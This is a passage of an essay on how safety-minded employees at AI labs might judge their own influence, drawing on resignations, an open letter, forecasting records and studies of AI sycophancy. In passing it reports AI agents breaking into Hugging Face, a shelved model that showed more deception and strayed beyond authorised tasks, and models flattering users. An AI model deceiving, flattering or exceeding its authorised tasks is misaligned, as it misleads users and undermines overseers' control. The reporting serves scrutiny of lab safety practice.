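Carlsmith did contribute to the constitution, and Anthropic named Carlsmith among its authors when it published a new version in January 2026. Other people were already working on it when Carlsmith arrived, so Anthropic would almost certainly have published one anyway. Carlsmith's counterfactual impact depends on which passages would have been different without Carlsmith and how much those passages affect the models. Tech Brew (2026) mentions the constitution's hard ban on helping to make biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, which Anthropic would surely have included anyway. One philosopher is more likely to have changed a passage about a question that colleagues hadn't settled. Successive drafts and the comments on them could show whether that happened.

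### Three resignations

Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research team, resigned on 9 February 2026 and posted the letter he had shared with colleagues. He warned that the world was in peril from AI and from "a whole series of interconnected crises". He also wrote that he had repeatedly seen, in himself and at the company, how hard it is to let values govern actions. NDTV's *Anthropic's Head Of AI Safety Quits, Warns Of 'World In Peril'* reported a conflict of values. NE Herald's *'World in peril'* (2026) reported that many commentators suggested compromises on safety had prompted him to leave.

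Sharma's letter doesn't identify any such compromise, and its most specific claims are about success. He wrote that he had achieved what he wanted at Anthropic, including developing and deploying defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism. People have treated the letter as evidence against influence from within, though it lists things he helped to change. But Anthropic would probably have built some defences without him, because its published safety policy already required stronger protections against biological weapons once its models became capable enough. Those defences might have arrived later or worked less well, but only people who saw the project could judge that.

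In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, Brundage wrote that he had already told executives and the board a fair amount about what the company needed to do. That could mean that the job was largely finished, or that the executives had stopped listening.

Jacob Coxon was much blunter when he resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". He also challenged the replaceability defence, asking other researchers whether they should put their heads down because "it's happening anyway" or call for different conditions. Nolan (2026) quotes this appeal in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*.

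In an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Coxon said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He worried that it would, because a company under pressure to race has to cut corners. He had been at Anthropic for only four months, so his resignation is weak evidence that he or anyone else had tried to influence the company and failed. Much of his case was a prediction, which he could have stated so that others could score it. For example, he could have given a probability that Anthropic would release a model by September 2027 without completing a test its own policy required.

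He left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, so it is hard to argue that he was protecting their value. He still held OpenAI shares, and money could have affected his decision in other ways, but his willingness to give some up is better evidence of sincerity than a letter from someone who has already sold their shares.

David Robinson spent three and a half years at OpenAI, where he helped draft the Preparedness Framework, its rules for handling catastrophic risks, and oversaw the safety reports for 12 major launches. On 3 October 2026, he explained in *The Atlantic* why he had quit. He wrote that OpenAI was failing to take enough care "as the company sprints from one launch to the next." He wanted AI companies to copy the layered safeguards of nuclear power and aviation, according to a Reuters article carried by The Express Tribune, *OpenAI safety employee quits,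 says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026). OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down.

Robinson's work had visible results in OpenAI's framework and published reports. But rival companies publish similar reports, and California has required them from large developers since January 2026, so OpenAI would probably have produced something like them without him. It matters more whether the reports ever changed a launch or only described it. An insider could check by comparing drafts with launch decisions and looking for a safeguard that OpenAI added because the report's writer could not honestly say it existed.

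Robinson also wrote that OpenAI's practice of releasing systems and then fixing their problems guarantees periodic failures, and that "the scale of those failures is growing", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). The break-in at Hugging Face fits this claim. Outsiders could check it further by counting the incidents OpenAI discloses over the next year and rating their severity, although a rise might mean only that the company was disclosing more.

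Matias (2026), a researcher who knows Robinson, took Robinson's resignation as a sign that he had found the problem "too endemic to solve from the inside". 凤凰网's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026), published on a Chinese news site, quotes a sceptic who wanted everyone who leaves an AI company for reasons of conscience to disclose how many shares they hold and have sold. Disclosure would help readers judge motives, but Robinson's claims about OpenAI's launches could be true however much he earned there.

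### Colleagues who share the concern and stay

The day after Coxon resigned, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him about the danger and put the chance that AI will kill everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. He wrote, "I believe Anthropic is trying its best," but added that it had no plan yet for making superintelligence safe and was not clearly on track to find one. Hubinger decided he could keep working under the reasoning that a competitor would go ahead anyway, which Coxon had decided he could no longer do, according to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*.

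Coxon's decision to leave and Hubinger's to stay don't necessarily conflict, because they did different jobs. Coxon helped to make models more capable, while Hubinger works on making them safe. Someone who accepted 80,000 Hours' advice about roles and both men's view of the danger might tell Coxon to leave and Hubinger to stay. Hubinger's choice is therefore a poor justification for a job like Coxon's, and Coxon's resignation doesn't show that Hubinger's work is useless.

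Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, wrote in a personal capacity that senior staff at AI companies worry more than junior staff do. He thinks commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors stop the companies from slowing down. If he is right about senior staff, making leaders more worried may achieve little, because many are worried already. An employee would do better to forecast whether a worried executive will delay something when the delay would cost the company money.

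In the passages that journalists quoted, neither Hubinger nor Marks estimated what he changes by staying. Their posts are good evidence of what they believe and of the freedom some Anthropic staff have to say it, but much weaker evidence of influence over the company's decisions. Both men may have better evidence that they can't publish.

Employees who stay at a lab can have financial motives too. When a reader objected to Carlsmith holding Anthropic shares, Carlsmith accepted that the shares could bias an employee's judgement but planned to take them for the time being, partly to give money away. An outsider who discounts a leaver's statement because the leaver is rich should also discount a stayer's, because the stayer may lose money if the company slows down.

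### The letter and the calls for a slowdown

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. Nolan put the number of signatories at more than 1,300 by early September, including senior researchers at OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic. Company leaders then began to call for a slowdown. Their employees may have influenced them, but the order of events leaves room for other explanations.

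| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| July | OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face |
| 28 July | Employees publish *Pacing the Frontier* |
| 28 August | OpenAI starts training a model much more powerful than any it has released |
| 2 September | A US congressman presses Anthropic for details of its own models' security incidents |
| 6 September | Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, supports a voluntary slowdown and binding rules |
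| 8 September | Coxon resigns |
| By 13 September | Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, responds to Coxon and publishes a plan |
| By 3 October | Altman backs Amodei's call to slow down |

Coxon can't have caused Pachocki's statement, which came two days earlier. He may have influenced Amodei's, since the blogger paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, quotes Amodei as saying "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him". But Amodei published the plan within five days of the resignation. If he had already drafted it in August, Coxon could have affected its timing and wording, but not the decision to write it. The date of the first draft would largely settle whether Coxon could have influenced that decision.

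The letter preceded all the leaders' statements, and the leaders must have known about it, so the claim that it influenced them passes a hoop test, but no stronger one. The title of Amodei's November proposals, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, is another clue because it is very close to the letter's title. But borrowed wording mainly shows contribution, as with the researcher's phrases in the committee's minutes. Amodei could have picked up the word "pace" almost anywhere, since guests on The Cognitive Revolution's *AI:AM Highlights* (2026) were already debating "coordinated industry pacing mechanisms" by the first week of September.

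The security incidents may have caused both the letter and the leaders' statements. Nolan reported that the incidents alarmed many researchers inside the companies. They also gave executives a direct reason to worry about losing control of their models. Executives had commercial reasons for their statements as well. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, and a rule that binds every competitor puts each company at less of a disadvantage than slowing down alone. Employees may also have signed partly because they knew their leaders were sympathetic, in which case the leaders influenced the letter.

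Nolan makes the most direct causal claim, that the letter and the concerns behind it were part of why OpenAI and Anthropic paused training. But the companies paused to investigate the incidents, which was enough reason to pause without the letter. A month after the letter, OpenAI began training its much more powerful model. The letter may have changed what leaders were willing to say publicly sooner than it changed what their companies did.

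Even if the letter persuaded the leaders, any one signatory probably had almost no counterfactual impact, because a letter with 1,299 names would have had the same effect as one with 1,300. The organisers and the first few senior signatories may have been much harder to replace. An employee who helped with the letter could record which of the people they asked then signed, and estimate how many would have signed anyway.

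Coxon's effect on public attention is easier to see. His posts had 169 million views by 13 September, which paddo puts at 28 times the figure for Leike's resignation. The two men made broadly similar complaints, and Coxon acknowledged that he was revealing no secrets, according to Gizmodo. The AI newsletter Interconnects called his departure a "fairly innocuous event" that happened to come in a very different environment. An employee who expects their own resignation to raise the alarm should therefore estimate the size of the audience as a wide range. The view count doesn't show how many people changed their minds, or whether a different resignation a week later would have had the same effect.

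### OpenAI's shelved model

In late September 2026 OpenAI abandoned the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model acts as its developers intend. A Reuters report of 28 September, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, adds that the model had shown more deception and more trouble staying within authorised tasks.

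This case supports a causal claim better than the letter does. The tests came before the decision, the company gave the results as its reason, and few steps separate a failed test from a cancelled release. A company also has little to gain from announcing that its new product is deceptive. If the account is accurate, safety work inside OpenAI stopped a planned launch that the company presumably expected to profit from.

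Other factors could still explain part of the decision. Customers don't want a model that deceives them or exceeds its instructions, so a company with no interest in catastrophic risk might also have held it back. OpenAI was under unusual scrutiny after the Hugging Face break-in and the public argument about slowing down. It may also have known that a better model was nearly ready, which would have made shelving this one less of a loss. It released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November.

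The evidence that would distinguish between these explanations is inside OpenAI. If the company set the pass mark before testing the model, and the model narrowly missed it, the rule probably made the difference. If executives chose the pass mark after seeing the results, commercial reasons or outside pressure may have mattered more. It would also help to know whether anyone senior argued for releasing the model anyway, and whether OpenAI had released earlier models with similar results.

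Even if an effect were confirmed, a group and its procedures would deserve most of the credit. If any of several testers could have found the deception, none of them was necessary. Someone who had designed the decisive test a year earlier, when nobody else was planning one, would have a stronger claim to counterfactual impact. So would a manager who had persuaded the leadership to make the pass mark binding.

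*OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports both the decision and Robinson's essay about OpenAI's lack of care, which came within days of each other. The two are compatible, since a company can stop one bad release and still be too careless overall. Rules and habits that Robinson had helped to establish may also have made the decision more likely. If so, his influence produced its clearest result around the time he gave up on the company, and he may never learn whether he deserved any credit for it.

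### The selection problem

People who leave an AI company can explain themselves in public more freely than people who stay. Current employees are bound by confidentiality agreements, and OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers gave them a new reason to be cautious. Public statements are therefore a biased sample of employees' experiences, and the bias can be large.

Suppose 400 worried employees each try to change something at their company, and half of them succeed. Of the 200 who fail, 40 leave and 20 of those explain why in public. Of the 200 who succeed, eight leave and two of those write about it. Readers then see 22 statements, 20 of them about failure. They might conclude that trying to change a company from within works about 9% of the time, when it worked 50% of the time.

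These numbers are invented, and the bias can also run the other way. A company may let staff describe the improvements they made but not the proposals it rejected. Frustrated people may leave quietly because they want another job in the industry. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune (*Exodus at OpenAI*, 2024) that nearly half of the company's staff working on the safety of human-level AI had left, and he described a chilling effect on those inside. Only some of those who left have publicly explained why.

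Readers are also more likely to see statements that attract attention. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, observed that people had been saying much the same thing as Coxon for a long time. A list of famous resignations overrepresents those with dramatic wording and good timing. It will probably leave out someone who spent five years winning small improvements and then moved to a university.

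Successful prevention is especially hard for outsiders to see. If a tester finds a dangerous flaw and engineers fix it before the launch, the public sees an ordinary launch. Outsiders learned about GPT-6.1 Astra because OpenAI cancelled a whole release and the press found out, but they would have been much less likely to hear about a two-week delay. Official pressure doesn't always reveal more. The Office of Representative Casar (2026) complained that Anthropic had failed to release logs of its models' security incidents and had not fully answered most of the congressman's questions.

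A fairer test would follow a group of people chosen before anyone knew the outcomes. One possible group is the signatories of the July letter whose names are public. In July 2027 a researcher could ask all of them what they had tried to change, what had happened, and whether they still had the same job. Answers from people who had left quietly, or stayed and failed, would be the most valuable because such cases seldom appear in the press. The results would apply only to employees willing to sign such a letter, and confidentiality would still limit what they could say.

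A biased sample can still show that something is possible. The GPT-6.1 Astra case is good evidence that safety staff, working through established tests, can stop a release at a company that is racing its rivals. The superalignment team's case shows that a public promise and two eminent leaders may not be enough to secure resources for even a year. The slowdown calls suggest that executives will sometimes adopt their employees' arguments in public, but they don't yet suggest that executives will act on those arguments when that requires a large sacrifice.

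These cases don't show how often an ordinary employee succeeds, how much would have changed if a particular person had left, or whether the benefit of safety work exceeds the help it gives to dangerous development. For example, OpenAI's tests kept one model from being released to the public, but the people who ran them also showed the company what its next model would have to do better, and GPT-6.2 Astra was on sale within two months.

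## How does a record get bent, and what prevents it?

An employee who keeps a private record usually wants to find that they were right to take the job, even though they have nobody else to please. They can keep the record for years without writing anything false and still never let it change their mind.

### Flattering records

The researcher's ten forecasts for 2027 earned a Brier score of 0.282, which was worse than saying 50% every time. A few small decisions would have hidden this. Suppose the team held eight monthly meetings with the people who train the models, when the forecast required nine. Counting a long lunch as the ninth would have improved the score to 0.202. If the researcher had instead left the forecasts about meetings and published results unscored, on the grounds that the wording was unclear, the other eight would have averaged 0.171. Adding ten forecasts at 95% about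 events that were bound to happen, such as the team filing its reports, would have brought the score for all twenty to 0.142. Easy forecasts are useful for practising calibration, but they need a separate score.

An employee can avoid bad scores altogether by making vague predictions. One good meeting is enough to count "The company will listen to us more" as correct. Someone who logs an attempt only after it succeeds will also have no failures on record.

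Keeping score can also change what the researcher works on. The Brier score gives a new report format the same weight as a rule requiring the chief executive to explain any decision to overrule the team. If the researcher spent 150 hours on the format and ten on the rule, the score would not show the imbalance. Before the year starts, the researcher can ask a colleague to rank the ten changes by importance, then compare that ranking with the logged hours at the end of the year.

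A disappointed employee may also claim that things would have been worse without them. Suppose the company cuts its testing period from 14 days to seven, and the employee says it would otherwise have been two. This may be true, and slowing a decline is real influence. But anyone can make this claim after any result, because a worse one is always imaginable. To make it testable, the employee has to forecast the decline in January, for example by giving a 30% chance that testing will fall below five days if they object and a 60% chance if they don't. They can then look for evidence that a deeper cut was considered, such as a draft schedule that allows only two days. Without an earlier forecast or such evidence, the claim should count for nothing in the review.

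### How experts defended failed forecasts

The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent almost 20 years collecting forecasts from experts on politics and economics, most of whom had doctorates. *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, Collins's review of the resulting book, describes how the experts typically estimated the likelihood of each of three outcomes, such as a government losing ground, holding its position or gaining strength at the next election. Their forecasts were barely better than giving every outcome a one-in-three chance.

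Tetlock also asked experts to explain forecasts that had failed. Many said they had been almost right. An expert who had expected Quebec to leave Canada, for instance, could point out that 49.4% of voters chose sovereignty in the 1995 referendum. Others said that only their timing was wrong and the event would still happen. Some said they had made "the right mistake", because it was better to be safe than sorry.

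Any of these excuses can be valid, but the experts used them selectively. According to Collins, almost nobody who asked for leniency over a near miss offered it to people who had predicted the opposite. When Tetlock adjusted the scores to allow for "right mistakes", the experts who relied most on one big idea, whom he called hedgehogs, still did worse than those who drew on many smaller ones. The hedgehogs also argued that the questions covered too short a period to reveal long-term trends, but their political views differed so much that only a few of them could be right about those trends.

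Tetlock could estimate how far a surprise should have changed an expert's mind. The experts had said in advance how likely each outcome was if their own understanding was right, and how likely it was if a rival one was right, so he could calculate the change using Bayes' theorem. Hedgehogs made about 19% of that change, and the others, whom Tetlock called foxes, made about 59%. If a result should have lowered an expert's confidence by 20 percentage points, a typical hedgehog would have lowered it by about four and a typical fox by about 12.

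Experts can also hold on to a belief by revising their account of what would otherwise have happened. In *Fireside Chat with Philip Tetlock*, Tetlock recalled that neither American liberals nor conservatives had expected Mikhail Gorbachev to reform the Soviet Union so radically, yet nearly everyone felt they had been right. Conservatives, who had thought the Soviet system would never change, concluded that American pressure had changed it. An employee whose company unexpectedly adopts a safety rule can just as easily conclude that their own pressure caused it.

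The researcher can allow for near misses if they treat successes and failures the same way. If they count eight meetings out of nine as almost a success, they should also count the new test for hidden abilities as almost a failure if the committee adopted it by one vote. They can allow for uncertain timing by forecasting for two dates from the start, such as a 40% chance that the company will fill the posts by December and a 65% chance by the following June. Calling a wrong forecast the "right mistake" confuses the probability of an event with the harm of ignoring it. An employee who thinks a 10% danger deserves urgent attention should say so under "reasons" and leave the probability at 10%.

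### The effectiveness trap

Employees who have had little impact so far often say their influence will come later. The best-known account of this reasoning comes from James Thomson, who was an East Asia specialist at the State Department and then on the National Security Council staff between 1961 and 1966. In *How Could Vietnam Happen?*, Thomson (1968) asked what had become of the officials who doubted the war.

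Many officials kept quiet to protect what Washington called their "effectiveness", a reputation built on training, style and connections. An official who objected too often might lose it, so giving way on one issue to stay effective on the next seemed wise. Resigning meant giving up any chance, however small, to prevent something bad. Thomson called this the effectiveness trap. He thought it kept officials from speaking out inside the government as well as from resigning, and that it affected even senior people whose place in history was already secure.

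Doubters who did speak up could become part of the routine. George Ball, the second-ranking official at the State Department, became the in-house devil's advocate on Vietnam. His colleagues occasionally asked him to speak, felt they had given his side a full hearing, and kept escalating the war. President Johnson is said to have greeted another doubter, Bill Moyers, as "Mr. Stop-the-Bombing". Officials also used doubters to calm the public. One of Thomson's colleagues, who had his own doubts, spent three-quarters of his working days on public relations for the war. Thomson had to prepare a White House pamphlet called *Why Vietnam*, and fought unsuccessfully to add a question mark to the title.

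Thomson's article is better evidence of how the trap works than of how much harm it did, because he relied on his own memory and could not show that louder dissent would have worked. He accepted that matters might have got worse faster if Ball had kept silent or left earlier. Both men left the government in 1966, but that did not stop the war either, and it continued for years.

Thomson also recalled the hope that sustained many officials through 1965 and 1966, which was that "in six months" there would be a peace conference. An employee can turn a similar hope into a forecast. Suppose that in March 2028 the researcher decides not to object to a short testing period, so as to save goodwill for a campaign to set a binding minimum. They should log what they held back and write two forecasts:

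- By 30 September 2028, I will have asked the head of research in writing for a binding minimum. *Probability:* 80%.
- By 31 December 2028, the company will have adopted one. *Probability:* 30%. *Without me:* 10%.

The request depends almost entirely on the researcher, who can't easily blame the company if they never make it.

Waiting can be the better choice. A researcher might expect that objecting now would use up their goodwill and make a good decision five percentage points more likely. If they wait, they estimate a 60% chance that a similar decision will come up within a year, a 70% chance that they will still have a say in it, and a 50% chance that they will actually speak up. If they do, their saved goodwill would make a good decision 20 points more likely. The expected benefit of waiting is 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 20, or 4.2 points, so they should object now unless the later decision is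 more important. They can check the 50% estimate against the log. If they have held back four times to save goodwill for a later decision, and spoke up on only one of those later decisions, 50% is probably too high.

Patience makes most sense in an employee's first months, when they have little standing to use, or when the company has set a date for revising the policy in question. It is also more reasonable if smaller forecasts are coming true, but the employee should not count access, such as Ball's regular invitations to speak, as a result.

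Each disappointment should also reduce the researcher's confidence. Suppose they start out 50% confident that each half-year brings a 70% chance of having influence at this company, and otherwise expect never to have any. After six months without influence, the probability of the hopeful view falls to 23%, and after a year it falls to 8%. Thinking of new ways they might still gain influence can hide this decline. When Tetlock asked experts to break a question about the future of Canada into detailed scenarios, their probabilities added up to 158% on average, and the foxes' to 209%.

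### Outside scorers and advance commitments

The researcher would have found it harder to have the lunch counted as a meeting if someone else had been scoring. An outside scorer should have no stake in whether the employee stays, which rules out a manager, a partner who depends on the salary, and a friend who has just resigned in protest. If a colleague scores forecasts that rest on confidential evidence, the employee can share only the totals with a friend, and only with the company's permission.

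The scorer should see the resolution criterion and the evidence but not the probability, and should decide before hearing the employee's explanation. The scorer and employee can agree in advance to count doubtful successes as failures and doubtful harms as harms. Open Philanthropy's staff lacked this protection because they mostly scored themselves.

There is some evidence from science that results are more honest when researchers commit to outsiders early. With a Registered Report, a journal decides whether to publish a study by reviewing its plan, before anyone knows the results. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 Registered Reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers. The first hypothesis was supported in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the Registered Reports. Scheel and colleagues thought a plausible reason was that Registered Reports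 reduce selective publishing and false positives. But researchers may choose Registered Reports for riskier ideas, so the format may not explain the whole gap.

A date alone gives a record less protection. Brodeur, Cook and colleagues (2024), in *Do Preregistration and Preanalysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?*, examined randomised trials published in 15 leading economics journals. Many economists had registered their trials in advance without giving enough detail to limit what they did later. Brodeur and colleagues found no evidence that registration by itself reduced p-hacking, which means trying different analyses until one gives a statistically significant result. They did find signs of less p-hacking when the economists had also written an analysis plan. Similarly, a cryptographic hash can prove when an employee wrote a forecast, but it can't make a vague forecast more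 specific.

Fixed review dates prevent delay and also stop an employee from reviewing their impact only after a good month. The same problem occurs in statistics. If a scientist tests for a nonexistent effect after each of five equal batches of data and stops at the first result significant at the 5% level, they will "find" the effect about 14% of the time.

### AI models as scorers

An employee who can't find a suitable person could ask an AI model that the company allows for confidential material. Models are good at settling clear questions with public answers. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026), an automated system resolved 1,499 forecasting questions, and an expert forecaster who checked 100 of them found only four errors. But two of those errors were failures to declare a question void, and the system voided only one of the three questions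 that it should have. Forecasts about a company can easily become void, for instance when a reorganisation abolishes the team they mention.

Models also tend to agree with their users (sycophancy). *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein, 2026) tested 14 open-weight models on about 42,000 factual questions, posing each question alone, with a correct opinion from the user, and with an incorrect one. Every model did worse when the user was wrong. Accuracy fell most, by 29 percentage points to 28%, when the wording presented the wrong opinion as one the user and the model shared ("What do we think the answer is?"). Larger models were less affected by wrong opinions, so the best commercial models may be affected even less.

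Whether an employee influenced a decision is less clear-cut than a fact in a quiz. Huang, Fu and Ren (2026), in *SyPS*, tested nine open-weight models on questions of judgement, including posts by people who had asked strangers whether they had behaved badly and been told yes. The models were often more likely to side with the user when the user asked for reassurance or sounded distressed, and tended to be less likely to when the prompt asked for an independent judgement.

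How a claim is presented also affects how readily a model agrees with it. According to *Sweet Talkers* (2026), Kim and Khashabi found in *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025) that models whose answers were disputed gave in more often to feedback in a conversation than to the same kind of challenge in an evaluation task. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) cites evidence that models agree more with beliefs stated in the first person than in the third.

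To reduce the risk that a model flatters them, the employee should open a new session, paste in the criterion and the evidence, and ask for a verdict of true, false or void. They should leave out who wrote the forecast, its probability and the result they hope for. They can then repeat the request in another session, adding that the user believes the forecast failed. If the verdict changes, a person should decide. Someone should also check a sample of the stable verdicts, because a model can be wrong for reasons other than flattery. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) makes a similar point about moral questions, on which models and people often disagree even without flattery.

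Talking over a bad year with a chatbot may be unwise. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. In experiments with 2,405 participants, even one conversation with a sycophantic model made people less willing to take responsibility for their part in a conflict.

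### A stopping threshold

Suppose the researcher stays on the evaluation team for 2028 and sets a stopping threshold with the number and date that Joe Carlsmith's lacked. In January they choose eight changes that need the leadership's agreement and that the company would probably not make on its own. They give each a 40% chance if they work for it and a 10% chance if they don't, and write:

- *Threshold:* If the company makes fewer than two of the eight changes by 31 December 2028, I will change my role or my methods by 31 March 2029. If the same happens in 2029 with eight new changes, I will leave by 31 March 2030.
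- *Harm:* If I spend more than 200 hours in either year on work that makes models more capable, I will leave by the following 31 March, whatever else I achieve.
- *Scorer:* A colleague with access will count the changes by 15 January. Two friends outside the company will hear only the number.
- *Exception:* If the company releases no major model in a year, I will extend that year's deadline by six months, once.

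The researcher can test this rule before relying on it. It should rarely trigger by bad luck if their estimates are right, and should usually trigger if their work makes no difference. The table compares it with three alternatives, assuming the changes are independent.

| Result that triggers the rule | Chance if the estimates are right | Chance if the work makes no difference |
|---|---|---|
| None of the eight changes | 2% | 43% |
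| Fewer than two | 11% | 81% |
| Fewer than three | 32% | 96% |
| Fewer than two, in two years running | 1% | 66% |

A researcher with real influence would still have a bad year, meaning one with fewer than two changes, about one time in nine. That risk of error is acceptable for changing role but high for giving up the job, so the researcher leaves only after a second bad year. If they began by thinking it equally likely that their work did or did not make a difference, one bad year would make it about 88% likely that it made none. A rushed year could prevent several changes at once, which makes bad luck more likely than the table suggests. The exception allows for one such cause, and the researcher should not add others after seeing the result.

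The rule of leaving only if the company makes none of the changes is too lax, because an employee with no influence would have a 57% chance of passing. Listing easy changes would also make the threshold useless. If the company had an even chance of making each change unprompted, it would make fewer than two only about 4% of the time, and the researcher could stay for decades because of other people's work. The rule "I will leave if it becomes clear that the leadership doesn't care about safety" is even more lax, since some executive will always do something that suggests they care.

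It also helps to test a new threshold on a past year. Seven of the researcher's ten changes for 2027 needed the leadership's agreement, and the company made one of those seven, so a rule of "fewer than two" would have applied. A researcher who then lowers the threshold for 2028 should ask why.

An employee may learn something during the year that makes the threshold foolish. They can change it, as long as they tell their friends why before anyone counts the results. They should also check when their shares vest. If a large payment is due in April, a promise to leave by 31 March will be much harder to keep.

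### Time and morale

Keeping the record could take a safety researcher about 25 hours a year, or a little over 1% of their working time. This is made up of five hours for ten careful forecasts, about eight for a weekly ten-minute log, three for monthly notes on capabilities, and nine for reviews and scoring. The time would be well spent if the record had a one-in-twenty chance of making the employee's next two years of work an eighth more valuable, for instance by moving them to a better role. It would be wasted if they would do the same job in the same way whatever the record showed. Employees who can't spare 25 hours could write down only their starting position, three forecasts with without-me estimates, and one threshold, which might take an afternoon.

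A more serious worry is that an employee who keeps asking whether they are replaceable may become discouraged, try less hard and lose influence they really had. Caruso and colleagues found a drop in satisfaction among hard-working group members, which is some evidence for this. An employee can limit the damage by writing their estimates of what would happen without them in January and not reopening them until a review. Campaigning for a proposal is harder for someone who rereads every week that it has an even chance of succeeding without them.

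The estimates can also raise morale. A log may show that managers agreed to requests the employee had expected them to refuse, and an employee can take pride in what their group achieved without claiming it as their own. But a few employees will find they have little influence and their work mostly helps to build systems they consider dangerous. Discouragement is then a reasonable response, and raising their morale would mainly benefit their employer.
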